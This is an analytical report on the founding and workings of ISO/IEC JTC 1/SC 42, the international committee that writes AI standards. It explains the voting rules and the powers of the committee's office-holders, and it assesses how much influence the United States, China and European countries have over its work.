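# The founding of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 and national stakes in AI standards

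## How an international standards committee works and what a country can gain from it

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the international committee that writes standards for artificial intelligence (AI). A standard is a document that sets out agreed terms, requirements or guidance for repeated use, such as the dimensions of a bank card or, in SC 42's case, the procedures an organisation should have in place when it develops or uses AI. The committee dates from 2017. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) administers it, and Wael Diab has chaired it from the start. Whether the United States, China or the European countries can steer its standards depends a good deal on what committee rules let a country do and on what the country gains if it succeeds.

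### The organisations and the people behind them

SC 42 has two parent organisations, both in Geneva. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic engineering, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers the other fields. Information technology spans both areas, so they run a joint committee for it, Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1). SC 42 is one of JTC 1's subcommittees. Each member of ISO and IEC is a national body representing one country. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for all ISO and IEC committees, gives every country one vote in JTC 1 and its subcommittees, so a small state's vote counts as much as China's.

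A national body may be private or part of the state. ANSI is a private non-profit organisation, while the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) is part of the state market regulator, which reports to the State Council. The experts who do the technical work may come from companies, government agencies or universities. Companies matter a great deal because somebody has to pay for the experts' time and travel. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) gives the example of an American firm with staff in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney, which could finance experts in several national delegations at once. ISO and IEC data record which country a person represents but not who employs them, so a count by country can miss a company's influence altogether.

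A national body chooses its status in each committee. A participating member (P-member) must vote on all formal questions and contribute to meetings, while an observer (O-member) receives the documents and may comment and attend. The P-member's duties are fairly light, so P-membership is weak evidence of influence. A P-member risks demotion if it misses a formal ballot, or if it misses two meetings in a row and has no expert in the technical work, but it first gets a reminder and a chance to respond.

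Some organisations take part without a vote. ISO's page for SC 42 lists the European Commission, the OECD and Consumers International among the committee's "category A" liaisons. These liaisons may propose new standards, comment on drafts and appoint experts, who can lead projects. The Commission can therefore take part in SC 42 without going through a national body.

### From proposal to published standard

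In a letter of May 2026, ISO (2026) announced that the 2026 edition of the Directives would apply from 5 October 2026 and replace the separate supplement under which JTC 1 committees had worked. Most of SC 42's history took place under older rules, so details of past episodes may differ from what follows.

Suppose a national body wants a standard for testing AI systems that screen job applicants, and the committee has 30 P-members. The national body submits a proposal, nominates a project leader and attaches a first draft, or at least an outline. The P-members then vote by correspondence, normally over twelve weeks. The proposal passes if two-thirds of the P-members voting approve it and at least five of the approving members commit experts to the work. (Four are enough in a committee with 16 or fewer P-members.) If all 30 vote, eleven negative votes stop the project at this stage, but a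 negative vote counts only if the member gives a reason. A proposal can also fail because too few of the members that approve it offer experts. The proposing country's main advantage is probably the draft, since everyone else starts by reacting to it.

The project next goes to a working group, where countries have no votes. P-members appoint the experts, but the experts act in a personal capacity and work by consensus. The group drafts much of the detailed wording, so a country with several well-prepared experts can influence the text more than one that only votes in the ballots, although the committee may cap the number of experts each member appoints.

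When the working group agrees on a text, the secretariat circulates it as a committee draft, usually for eight weeks. This is the principal stage for national comments, and the committee must respond to each one. Countries can also delay a draft at this stage. If two P-members disagree with the secretariat's plan to issue a revised draft or move to the next stage, the draft goes to a meeting, and successive drafts follow until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues by an important part of the interests concerned. But ISO/IEC add that sustained opposition is not a veto. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve it, and if they fail, they may record it and proceed.

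Then comes the enquiry ballot, the stage at which ISO calls the text a Draft International Standard. All national bodies may vote, including those that do not belong to the committee, and they have twelve weeks. The draft passes if it meets two conditions:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are negative.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. If 30 P-members vote and the result is 22 to 8, the draft meets the first condition with 73 per cent in favour but fails the second, because 26.7 per cent are against. At 23 to 7, the negative share falls to 23.3 per cent and the draft passes, so at least eight countries must vote against this draft to block it. Votes from outside the P-membership can change the result in either direction, as the last two rows below show.

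| P-member votes (for–against) | Other votes (for–against) | P-members in favour | Negative share of all votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–8 | none | 73.3% | 26.7% | fails |
| 23–7 | none | 76.7% | 23.3% | passes |
| 23–7 | 3–3 | 76.7% | 27.8% | fails |
| 22–8 | 3–0 | 73.3% | 24.2% | passes |

Abstentions make blocking easier. If ten of the 30 P-members abstain and only the other 20 vote, six negative votes are enough. But a blocking bloc mostly gains a chance to renegotiate. After a failed ballot, the chair can put a revised draft to a new eight-week vote, return it to the committee for comments, or convert it into a draft technical specification, a less demanding type of document. Cancelling the project requires a committee decision.

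A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If it needs technical changes, the next step is usually a final draft and a six-week vote under the same two conditions. No further technical changes are allowed at that stage, so a country that still dislikes the text can only vote yes, vote no or abstain.

The 2026 rules make delay a more effective way to stop a standard. The Office of the CEO, the central staff of ISO or IEC, cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though an international standard can receive one extension of up to twelve months. In principle, opponents may therefore be able to defeat a project by prolonging the comment rounds, without gathering enough votes to block it. Formal appeals are less useful to them. A national body has eight weeks to appeal against a decision, and appeals over drafts are admissible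 only if they raise a question of principle or if the content might harm the reputation of ISO or IEC. Work continues through the approval stage while an appeal is pending.

Some committee publications do not have to pass these tests. A technical report, which contains information but no requirements, needs only a simple majority of the P-members voting, and a technical specification needs two-thirds. Including these documents in a count of a country's "standards" gives a wrong idea of how much agreement that country had to win.

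### What the office-holders may do

Claims about national influence often involve four offices: the secretariat, the chair, the convenor and the project editor. Whoever holds one of them must act "in a purely international capacity" and set aside any national position. This duty is hard to enforce, so it matters what powers each office actually has.

The secretariat is a national body that administers the committee and appoints its committee manager. It sets agendas, distributes drafts, compiles comments, helps to set priorities and target dates, and may propose starting new projects or cancelling weak ones. It also nominates the chair. It gets no extra vote and cannot approve a standard or overrule the members. The parent committee allocates a subcommittee's secretariat, but if two or more national bodies want the post, the technical management board decides. There is no fixed term. A national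 body can give up the post on twelve months' notice, and the parent committee's P-members can reallocate it by majority vote only if the holder persistently fails to do the job. ANSI is the secretariat of JTC 1 (ISO/IEC, 2024) and of SC 42.

The chair's position is less secure. Two-thirds of the parent committee's P-members that vote must approve a subcommittee's chair. The first term is at most six years, extensions run for up to three, and nobody may chair the same committee for more than nine years in total. ISO's page for SC 42 lists Diab as chair until the end of 2027, roughly ten years after the committee's creation. A further extension looks impossible under the current rules, and it is unclear how the existing term fits the nine-year limit, though earlier editions of the rules governed the earlier appointments. The 2026 edition also encourages secretariats to consider candidates from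 other countries.

A chair has no vote and cannot serve as a national delegate in the same committee. The chair's power comes mainly from deciding whether the members have reached consensus, whose opposition counts as "sustained", whether to skip the committee draft stage and what happens to a draft after the enquiry ballot. The chair must consult other officers on most of these decisions, and two P-members who disagree with the decision after an enquiry ballot can force a discussion at a meeting. A biased chair could still favour one side a fair amount within the rules before anyone had grounds for appeal.

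A convenor leads a working group and so is closest to the drafting. The committee appoints convenors for terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms, and holds a ballot if there is more than one candidate. Convenors call the meetings, steer the experts towards consensus and can invite an outside guest to at most two meetings. They report to the committee and cannot adopt a text themselves. The project editor manages a single draft and must follow the group's editing instructions. The editor has some choice over phrasing, but any expert in the group can object. The proposing country nominates the project leader, who edits the draft if the project has no editor.

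Outsiders can observe little of this. The Directives bar journalists from meetings and forbid participants to comment publicly on other people's positions. Recordings must be destroyed once the minutes are approved. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, has recommended that standards organisations publish more data on votes, proposals and contributions. Without it, researchers have to infer influence from committee posts, project lists and what participants are willing to tell them.

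### Why governments care

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary until a law or contract makes use of them. This happens often enough to give their wording commercial value. A buyer can demand compliance in a tender, a regulator can copy a requirement into its rules, and EU law attaches legal effects to certain European standards, known as harmonised standards.

Market access is the most direct gain. As the International Trade Centre's *International standards* explains, technical rules that vary from country to country can impede exporters and can serve as disguised protection for local firms. A single international standard lowers that barrier, but more for some companies than for others. A company whose products and internal procedures already match the standard has little to change, while its competitor may have to redesign a product, retrain staff or pay for new tests, and loses time doing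 so. Governments that want their own industry's practice in the standard are trying to leave those adjustments to others.

Trade law makes international standards more important to governments. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that needs a technical regulation must use relevant international standards "as a basis" for it, where they exist or are about to be completed. If a regulation serves an aim such as safety and accords with the relevant international standards, it is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Other members can rebut this presumption, but the burden is on them to do so.

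The duty has wide exceptions. A government may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate means of reaching a legitimate objective, such as national security, human health and safety, environmental protection or the prevention of deceptive practices. The agreement gives climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as examples of why a standard might be unsuitable. Departing from a standard takes more work if it may significantly affect trade, because the government must then announce its plan early, notify the other members, take their comments into account and justify the measure on request. It can postpone the notice and comment steps if an urgent problem of safety, health, environmental protection or national security arises.

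The agreement is also harder to apply to AI because it covers products and their production methods but not services. A standard for software inside a medical device easily fits that scope. It is much less clear how far the duty applies to an AI system that a company offers only as an online service, or to a standard on how an organisation manages its use of AI.

Patents can bring income as well. A standard may require a patented technique if there are technical reasons for it, and anyone who wants to comply may then need a licence. ISO and IEC limit this advantage by requiring the patent holder to declare that it is willing to license worldwide on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Without that declaration, they cannot publish the standard unless their governing boards authorise it. Patent income is probably a stronger motive in telecommunications, where devices must share the same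 technical interface, than in work on AI terminology or risk management.

Governments also speak of values and prestige. The Australian government wants standards for emerging technologies to reflect the country's "values, innovations and expertise", and its 2017 foreign policy white paper treated standards as part of soft power. The United States and the European Union have similar aims in their strategies. The United States Studies Centre warns against reading too much into such documents, because mentioning standards does not by itself put more experts into working groups, and in many Western countries companies still mostly decide whether to send them.

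## How SC 42 was created: committee records and insider reports

JTC 1 decided to create SC 42 on 6 October 2017, the last day of its annual plenary meeting in Vladivostok. The fullest record of the decision is a ballot paper (IEC, 2017) that IEC circulated on 20 October to its Standardization Management Board, which supervises IEC's technical committees. Under a new rule, this board and its ISO counterpart, the Technical Management Board, both had to ratify the scope of any new JTC 1 subcommittee. The paper reproduces JTC 1's Resolution 12, which created the committee, and a form in which JTC 1's secretary, Lisa Rajchel, made the case for it.

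### What JTC 1 approved in Vladivostok

The vote was unanimous. Rajchel's form lists the 18 national bodies that approved the resolution: Australia, Canada, China, Finland, France, Germany, India, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Norway, Russia, Singapore, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. The attendance list, ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2-6 October 2017, Vladivostok, Russia* (2017), also includes Indonesia and the Netherlands. They may have been observers or absent from the vote, and either would be consistent with a unanimous result.

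SC 42's scope is "standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence". The committee is to be the "focus and proponent" of JTC 1's own AI programme and to guide other JTC 1, IEC and ISO committees that develop AI applications. A committee on medical software could therefore ask SC 42 for advice on AI, but the scope gives SC 42 no power to overrule that committee. JTC 1 recommended four topics: foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness and societal concerns. Rajchel's form added a fifth, the big data projects of JTC 1's Working Group 9.

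JTC 1 had already published vocabularies for expert systems, machine learning and neural networks, the earliest in 1995, and had merged them into its general IT vocabulary in 2015. Rajchel argued that more was necessary because products using AI had multiplied over the previous ten years, helped by abundant data and computing power, and because governments were considering regulation. One of JTC 1's internal groups, on emerging technology, had looked at national AI strategies, industry collaborations, open source projects and autonomous vehicles. JTC 1 knew of nobody else developing anything that would overlap with the new committee's work.

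Two proposals for AI standards were already out for ballot when the plenary met, and JTC 1 recommended assigning them to SC 42 if they passed. The resolution does not give their titles, but they were almost certainly ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, and ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for AI systems that use machine learning. *Standardization Opportunities in Luxembourg* (2018), a presentation by the country's national body, ILNAS, lists these as the only two AI projects that SC 42 had approved by May 2018.

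### China's request for a vice-chair

Resolution 12 gave the secretariat to the United States and the chair to Wael Diab. It also recorded that China had offered to host the first meeting and had expressed interest in a vice-chair post through ISO's "twinning" process. JTC 1 noted this interest but did not create the post.

Twinning pairs an experienced ISO member with one that wants to learn a role. Until February 2018, each pair had to consist of a "developed" and a "developing" country, according to ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 59* (2018). China obtained posts this way. In March 2018, for example, ISO made China's SAC the co-secretariat of a subcommittee on nuclear reactor technology, twinned with the German national body (ISO, 2018).

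The request seems to have had no result in SC 42. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists the committee's current and former officers, including the secretaries of short-lived study groups, but no vice-chair. It is unclear whether China dropped the idea or somebody turned it down. A formal application would have become harder in June 2018, when ISO began requiring the junior partner to show that it needed to build capacity and requiring the Technical Management Board to approve every twinned chair. China would have had some trouble showing that need, because in the preceding weeks the same board had appointed or reappointed four committee chairs whom SAC had nominated.

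### The reported contest for the secretariat

Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) described a less harmonious founding in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*. Citing "people familiar with the process", they wrote that the secretariat election was "hotly contested" before ANSI won it. They called the choice of Beijing for the first meeting and of Diab, then a senior director at Huawei, as chair "a consolation of sorts to China".

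Countries may have competed for the secretariat even though the vote was unanimous. JTC 1 voted on a single text that covered the committee, its secretariat and its chair. A country that had wanted the secretariat could still vote for the text, since voting against it would have put the committee at risk without winning the post. Delegates also had good reason to settle any rivalry before the vote. If they did, the ballot paper would not show it, because the form has a space for the chosen secretariat but none for unsuccessful candidates. Rajchel, who filled in the form, was on ANSI's staff.

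The records are evidence against one account, that two countries maintained formal bids until the end. If the current rule on rival bids for a secretariat already applied in 2017, the technical management board should have decided between any bids that remained. Instead, JTC 1 allocated the secretariat itself, and the boards were asked only to ratify its choice. So if China or another country did compete with the United States, it probably withdrew before the vote on 6 October.

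The claim of a contest rests on this one article. Ding and colleagues did not identify their sources, the number of candidates or the loser, although the word "consolation" implies that China lost. The article also contains small errors about the Beijing meeting, such as counting four working groups when there were one working group and three study groups. Axios' *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules* repeated parts of the account in 2019 but had no new evidence about the founding. A contest of some kind is still quite plausible, since both countries had reasons to want the post and the sources may well have been present.

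The "consolation" is more doubtful. Ding and colleagues attributed the contest to their sources, but they cited no source for the consolation, which may be their own interpretation. China's offer to host is in the same resolution as the American secretariat, which is consistent with a bargain but also with China simply volunteering. Members take turns to host, and the next three meetings were in California, Dublin and Tokyo.

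### Diab's nationality and employers

Diab's appointment is even harder to see as a consolation to China. A secretariat normally nominates the chair, so he was probably ANSI's candidate, and JTC 1's list of officers gives his national body as "USA (ANSI)". For his appointment to console China, China would have had to see a Huawei employee from the American national body as a gain for itself. That is possible, as Huawei also sent people to Beijing with the Chinese delegation. But China asked for a vice-chair in the same resolution that appointed Diab, which suggests that it did not consider the chair its own.

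ANSI disclosed the SC 42 chair's employer in January 2018, when its call for American experts to join the committee introduced him as a senior director at Huawei. By September 2026, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), he was vice president of AI and internet-of-things standardisation and strategy at Futurewei Technologies. Futurewei has long been Huawei's research arm in the United States. The US Justice Department named it as a Huawei subsidiary in an indictment of both companies in February 2020, though the relationship may have changed since then.

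Diab is therefore hard to classify when counting posts by country. The United States has held both the secretariat and the chair of SC 42 from the beginning if posts are counted by national body. When SC 42 first met, Phil Wennblom of Intel also chaired the parent committee on behalf of the United States. If posts are counted by the employer's home country instead, SC 42's chair counts as Chinese rather than American, and the balance between the two countries looks quite different. A table of officers has to use one method, and readers seldom learn which entries would change under the other.

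Neither method shows how Diab has used the post. In its two notices, ANSI did not discuss how a chair's duty of neutrality applies to someone in his position, and his remarks in the 2018 notice were about the breadth of the committee's work. ANSI gave him a medal in 2025 for fostering cooperation among IT standards bodies, so the American side, at least, appears content with him. His employment is a reason to examine his decisions, such as whose objections he treated as serious enough to delay a draft, but it is not evidence that he favoured Huawei, China or the United States.

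### The ISO board's conditions

SC 42 faced resistance before its first meeting. IEC's board ratified the committee as proposed, but ISO's Technical Management Board (TMB) ratified it on 22 November 2017 on condition that the initial programme exclude societal concerns and the big data projects (ISO, 2017). The resolution attributes this condition to concerns of "some TMB members" and does not identify them or explain their objections.

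China, the United States and several European countries had all voted in Vladivostok for a resolution that recommended societal concerns as a topic, so the record does not support reading the dispute as one between China and the West. Some members of the ISO board may simply have thought that ethics was outside the remit of an information technology committee.

### The first meeting in Beijing

SC 42 held its first meeting in Beijing from 18 to 20 April 2018. ILNAS counted 87 delegates from 17 countries, including people from large and small companies, research organisations and national standards bodies. The committee then had 15 P-members and two O-members. By the end of May it had 19 P-members and five O-members.

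Ding and colleagues described the Chinese delegation as large. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a body under China's industry ministry, coordinated the delegation, and CESI vice president Sun Wenlong led it. Participants included Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, iFlytek, several universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. The delegation presented a new Chinese white paper on AI standards and proposed work on representing neural networks, compressing models and building knowledge maps.

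The delegates set up one working group and three study groups. Each study group was to examine a subject, propose projects and report to the next meeting.

| Group | Subject | Convenor |
|---|---|---|
| Working Group 1 | Foundational standards | Paul Cotton (Canada) |
| Study Group 1 | Computational approaches and characteristics of AI systems | Tangli Liu (China) |
| Study Group 2 | Trustworthiness | David Filip (Ireland) |
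| Study Group 3 | Use cases and applications | Fumihiro Maruyama (Japan) |

Ding and colleagues named the Chinese convenor as Liu Yuli of CESI, but JTC 1's list of former officers and ILNAS both give the name as Tangli Liu, so "Liu Yuli" is probably a mistake.

Chinese media presented the convenorship as a success. One article that Ding and colleagues quoted said it had raised China's "right to speak" on AI internationally, meaning its power to shape how others discuss the subject. The post was fairly modest. Liu's group was to study machine learning algorithms, reasoning methods and specialised systems such as computer vision, and could recommend new standards in these areas, but it had no draft of its own. The only two AI drafts belonged to the Canadian-led working group, and their editors came from Germany and the United Kingdom. China hosted the meeting, sent a big delegation and held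 one of the four convenorships. This gave it a good opportunity to influence later proposals, but little control over the committee's early work.

### How the committee recovered its full programme

The delegates passed 13 resolutions in Beijing, the first two in response to the ISO board. In Resolution 1, they requested the transfer of Working Group 9's big data projects, which JTC 1 had already agreed to in Vladivostok. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020) records that the JTC 1 secretary consulted the secretary of the ISO board and moved the projects soon after the meeting, on 7 May, after which Working Group 9 ceased to exist. SC 42 acquired a set of big data drafts already under way, in addition to its two on AI.

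Resolution 2, on societal concerns, was more cautious. The committee conceded that the term was very broad and could include matters outside JTC 1's scope, then asked the board to lift the exclusion on the terms set out in an accompanying document. According to ILNAS's summary, the document noted that JTC 1 already handled similar subjects, such as privacy protection, accessibility and measures of sustainability for data centres. For SC 42 it suggested algorithmic bias, the design of AI algorithms for human safety, and eavesdropping by AI systems. Engineers can at least partly define, measure or test these ethical problems, which probably made them easier for the board to accept.

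Ding and colleagues listed more topics, including AI "self-governance" and robotics. They warned that such a wide scope, combined with China's strong initial role, could let Chinese participants influence ethical and social norms. The worry has some basis, since a committee that writes about bias or transparency has to make some value judgements. But the wide scope came from the unanimous vote in Vladivostok and was not a Chinese addition, and every member would have the same chance to use it.

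On 28 May 2018 the ISO board approved the inclusion of "certain aspects" of societal concerns, without specifying which. IEC's original approval had already covered the subject, so the ISO decision completed the ratification, almost eight months after the vote in Vladivostok. The committee's business plan reports the approval but omits the restriction to "certain aspects", so anyone relying on it would think the board had approved the inclusion of societal concerns in full.

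The committee used its new freedom cautiously. In October 2018 it assigned societal concerns to its new working groups on trustworthiness and on use cases instead of creating a separate group. Its first project devoted to the subject, approved in April 2019 with a Swedish editor, was a purely informative technical report giving an overview.

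## How much influence each country has: posts, projects, policies and interviews

SC 42 has more than three times as many P-members as it had at its first meeting, and each new member reduces the weight of the others' votes. The 2018 figures below come from Luxembourg's national body, ILNAS. The later ones come from an archived page of ISO's website, the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) and Diab (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence*.

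| Date | P-members | O-members | One vote as a share of P-members' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 15 | 2 | 6.7% |
| End of May 2018 | 19 | 5 | 5.3% |
| January 2019 | 22 | 11 | 4.5% |
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | 3.2% |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 2.0% |

Europe looks strong in such counts. Thirteen of the 22 P-members in January 2019 belonged to CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, which includes the national bodies of Switzerland and the United Kingdom as well as those of EU countries. If all 22 P-members, and no other countries, had voted on a draft under today's enquiry rules, six negative votes would have blocked it. The CEN members had more than twice that number, but fewer than the 17 votes needed to pass a draft by themselves. The United States and China had one vote each, so together they would have needed four allies to block a draft.

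However, CEN's members do not have to vote together in SC 42, and the committee's resolutions show that they have split. They may also have lost their majority, because a third of the national bodies taking part now come from developing countries.

Votes matter less in the working groups. SC 42 has more than 800 experts. More than 100 of them are Chinese, according to the *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) by SESEC, the office of a European standards specialist posted to China. China has 2 per cent of the P-members' votes but roughly an eighth of the registered experts, though some of those experts may rarely attend or comment.

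### Who leads the groups and edits the drafts

The next table counts convenors and project editors. It includes the convenors SC 42 appointed, but not the co-convenors whom partner committees chose for joint groups. It also includes the project editors SC 42 reappointed at three of its October meetings, counting an editor with two drafts twice. The figures come from the business plan and from SC 42's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024).

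| Country | Convenors, Nov 2024 | Convenors, Sept 2025 | Editors, Oct 2019 | Editors, Oct 2020 | Editors, Oct 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Germany | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Japan | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| South Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| China | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
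| France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ireland | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy and Switzerland | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Australia, Austria and Sweden | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 27 |

Ireland had three convenors in September 2025, more than the United States and China combined, including those of the groups on foundational standards and trustworthiness. The United States also has the secretariat and the chair, but people from other countries lead most of the drafting.

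The entry for Working Group 2, on data, is in doubt. SESEC reported in December 2025 that Chinese experts convened both this group and Working Group 5, on computational approaches. The business plan, from three months earlier, lists David Boyd of the United States as convenor of Working Group 2. SC 42 met in Sydney between the two dates, so China may have taken over the post there, or SESEC may have made a mistake. If China did take over, it now leads two of the five ordinary working groups and the United States leads none.

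Editor counts from a single year can mislead. There were no American editors in October 2020 because the two from the previous autumn had finished their reports, not because the United States had withdrawn. The lists are also incomplete. In October 2024, for example, SC 42 appointed a South Korean editor to a new report on data profiles, and he does not appear among the 27 reappointments.

A bigger problem is that counting posts gives every project the same weight. Germany's four posts in 2024 included those for ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing how an AI system may affect people, and ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies' AI management systems. A German also edited ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management. Europe has adopted that standard, and SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) describes a Chinese national standard that draws on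 it and grades how well organisations manage AI risks. China's one post in 2020 was for an overview of computational approaches, a technical report without requirements. The gap in influence between Germany and China was probably much larger than the gap in posts.

An editor's nationality also does not show whose wording ended up in the text. Some organisations have influence without representing a country. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, takes part in SC 42 as a liaison without a vote, and two standards in the committee's series on testing AI now refer to its benchmarks. Europe gains most from liaisons. ISO's page for the committee lists 25 in category A. About eight represent European institutions, industries or interest groups, including the European Commission and the European Trade Union Confederation, and none of the 25 is a Chinese organisation.

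### Which countries object, and whether it helps them

SC 42's October 2024 resolutions are better evidence of influence than lists of posts, because they record who objected to what. The committee passed 34 resolutions, nine of them over objections. The United Kingdom objected six times, the United States four times, Australia and Germany twice each, France and Japan once each, and China not at all.

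Six of the resolutions sent proposals for new projects to a ballot of the members:

| Proposed project | Proposed editor from | Objections |
|---|---|---|
| Framework for describing machine learning models | China | United Kingdom, United States |
| Removing identities from machine learning data | India | United States |
| Assessing the reliability of AI systems | India | Australia, United Kingdom, United States |
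| Template for documenting ethical implications | South Korea | Germany, United Kingdom |
| Framework for human-machine teaming | Japan | None |
| Quality of generative AI's output data | India | Australia, Germany, United Kingdom, United States |

The United States opposed all three Indian proposals as well as the Chinese one, so its vote in the first row does not by itself show rivalry with China. The Indian proposal on generative AI met more objections than the Chinese proposal, although the Chinese proposal had the most abstentions, with seven, including those of France, South Korea and Sweden. The resolutions do not include reasons for the votes. The American and British delegates may have thought the proposals premature or badly drafted, or may have wanted fewer new projects.

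The objections had little effect. The Chinese proposal was an approved project by December 2025, and the business plan lists the quality of generative AI's output among the committee's new areas of work. The United States had both the secretariat and the chair, but could not keep the proposal off the ballot or the work programme. This is fairly good evidence that ANSI's posts do not give the United States control over what SC 42 works on. However, it comes from only one meeting, and countries that expect to lose may object in private or not at all.

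### China's claim to have led 78 standards

China's State Administration for Market Regulation held a press conference on AI standards on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the country had "spearheaded" 78 international AI standards. Of these, 29 are foundational standards on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

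The Chinese-language *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付 [Fu Lili], 2026) is more carefully worded. It uses the Chinese word for "lead" for the 29 foundational standards and a weaker phrase, roughly "coordinate and promote", for the other 49, which are sector standards. Its headline mentions only the 29. Chinese experts may well have led many of the sector standards too, but 29 is the safer figure for what the regulator said China had led.

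Many of these standards may not exist yet, since both reports use the word "development". Among Fu's examples, the first part of a series on predictive maintenance for industrial equipment had already been published, while a smart city project with experts from 16 countries had only just received approval.

SC 42 accounts for a small part of the total. In December 2025 SESEC listed six publications and five unfinished projects in SC 42 under Chinese leadership. The six publications were about 15 per cent of the 40 documents the committee had published by that September, and the five projects were about 8 per cent of its 61 active projects. Only two of the publications, ISO/IEC 5259-4 on managing data quality and ISO/IEC 5392 on knowledge engineering, are full international standards. Two more are technical specifications and two are technical reports. One of the unfinished projects will replace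 one of the published specifications, so the eleven documents cover ten subjects.

Even if all eleven are among the 29, that leaves 18. China is unlikely to have started 18 more projects in SC 42 in under a year, because the committee took on only 17 projects from all countries in the twelve months to September 2025. Many of the 18 are probably in other ISO and IEC committees. Chinese officials may also have counted more generously than SESEC, for example by including projects with joint editors. Most of the 49 sector standards almost certainly belong to other committees, since SC 42 concentrates on standards that apply across sectors.

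The regulator also took credit for the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. This seems to be ISO/IEC TS 25568, a China-led technical specification in SC 42 on the risks of generative AI. In December 2025, SESEC watched Chinese experts discuss a national standard on the same subject. The national standard's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also work on the international text and had borrowed its framework. Although China leads the international work, the drafters said the international specifications were unlikely to suit China directly, and they planned changes too large for the national standard to count as an adoption. Many of the experts present wanted to publish the national version first.

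### What governments say they want

Chinese aims have been fairly consistent since 2018. ISO/IEC 5392, published in 2024 under Chinese leadership, probably grew out of the work on knowledge maps that China proposed at SC 42's first meeting. Also in 2024, the industry ministry set a target of at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026 and participation in at least 20 international ones. Participation demands little, and by the regulator's count China would have met the international target comfortably.

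Most of China's effort goes into domestic standards. By December 2025 the Chinese plan included 344, 64 more than in July. Yang Lei of CESI, the institute that runs China's national counterpart to SC 42, told the counterpart's members that the country was moving from an "open-loop" AI industry, dependent on foreign chips, models and testing methods, to a "closed-loop" one that supplies its own. Foreign companies have only a small part in this work. Siemens was the only foreign company to help develop the first two parts of China's new national standard for large models. A government that wants its own standards at home may still want influence over other countries' standards, especially if its companies export.

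The United States has a different tradition, in which companies take the lead. The federal government's national standards strategy of May 2023 kept that principle and promised more public support for it. The White House was more openly competitive in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It accused Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in international bodies to counter authoritarian influence. The bodies named in the plan include the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency whose members are governments, but not ISO or IEC. The plan is therefore weak evidence of what the United States wants from SC 42.

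A smaller country such as Australia may be seeking recognition. More than 180 experts attended the October 2025 meeting in Sydney. Standards Australia (2025), the national standards body, presented the meeting as a sign of Australian leadership and spoke of making innovation "responsible and inclusive". Australia had one of the 27 editors reappointed in 2024, and it opposed two of that year's proposals without stopping either. Hosting the meeting gave Australia some prestige and probably some useful contacts, but no extra vote.

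### State coordination and company power

People who worry about Chinese influence usually point to the role of the state, and there is good evidence of coordination. SESEC records that China set up a national group for AI standardisation in 2018 under a State Council notice. In April 2026 CESI held a meeting on international AI standards for more than 30 experts and senior figures from companies and research institutes, which officials from three government departments also attended. Huawei reported on SC 42, Alibaba on internet standards, and a state-backed research academy on the International Telecommunication Union. A government that receives these reports can spot openings in several organisations at once and encourage its companies to divide the work.

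Complaints at the same meeting also suggest that China has far to go. Participants said that Chinese companies were poor at adapting to foreign rules and that technical standards were badly coordinated with industrial practice. Chinese companies also sometimes disagree among themselves. That same month, when experts reviewed a draft national standard for programming different makes of AI chip, the response was overwhelmingly negative because many large chip producers could not meet its requirements. If the state cannot easily get such a standard past its own industry, it will find it harder still in SC 42, where the voting rules require it to win over other countries.

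These rules limit what coordination can achieve, but a well-organised country can still submit more proposals, send more experts and keep working on a draft after others lose interest. China's large number of experts fits this pattern, but its 8 per cent share of active projects does not yet suggest that they have made it dominant.

In a 2023 article for *Review of Policy Research*, the political scientist Nora von Ingersleben-Seip compared technical standards bodies, where American and Chinese experts readily work together, with intergovernmental organisations, where governments are much less willing to agree on ethical standards for AI. She attributed the difference to who the members are, what they discuss and what they stand to gain from agreement. Engineers usually all benefit from sharing one specification, even if each would prefer a slightly different one, while governments arguing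 over values may see agreement itself as a loss.

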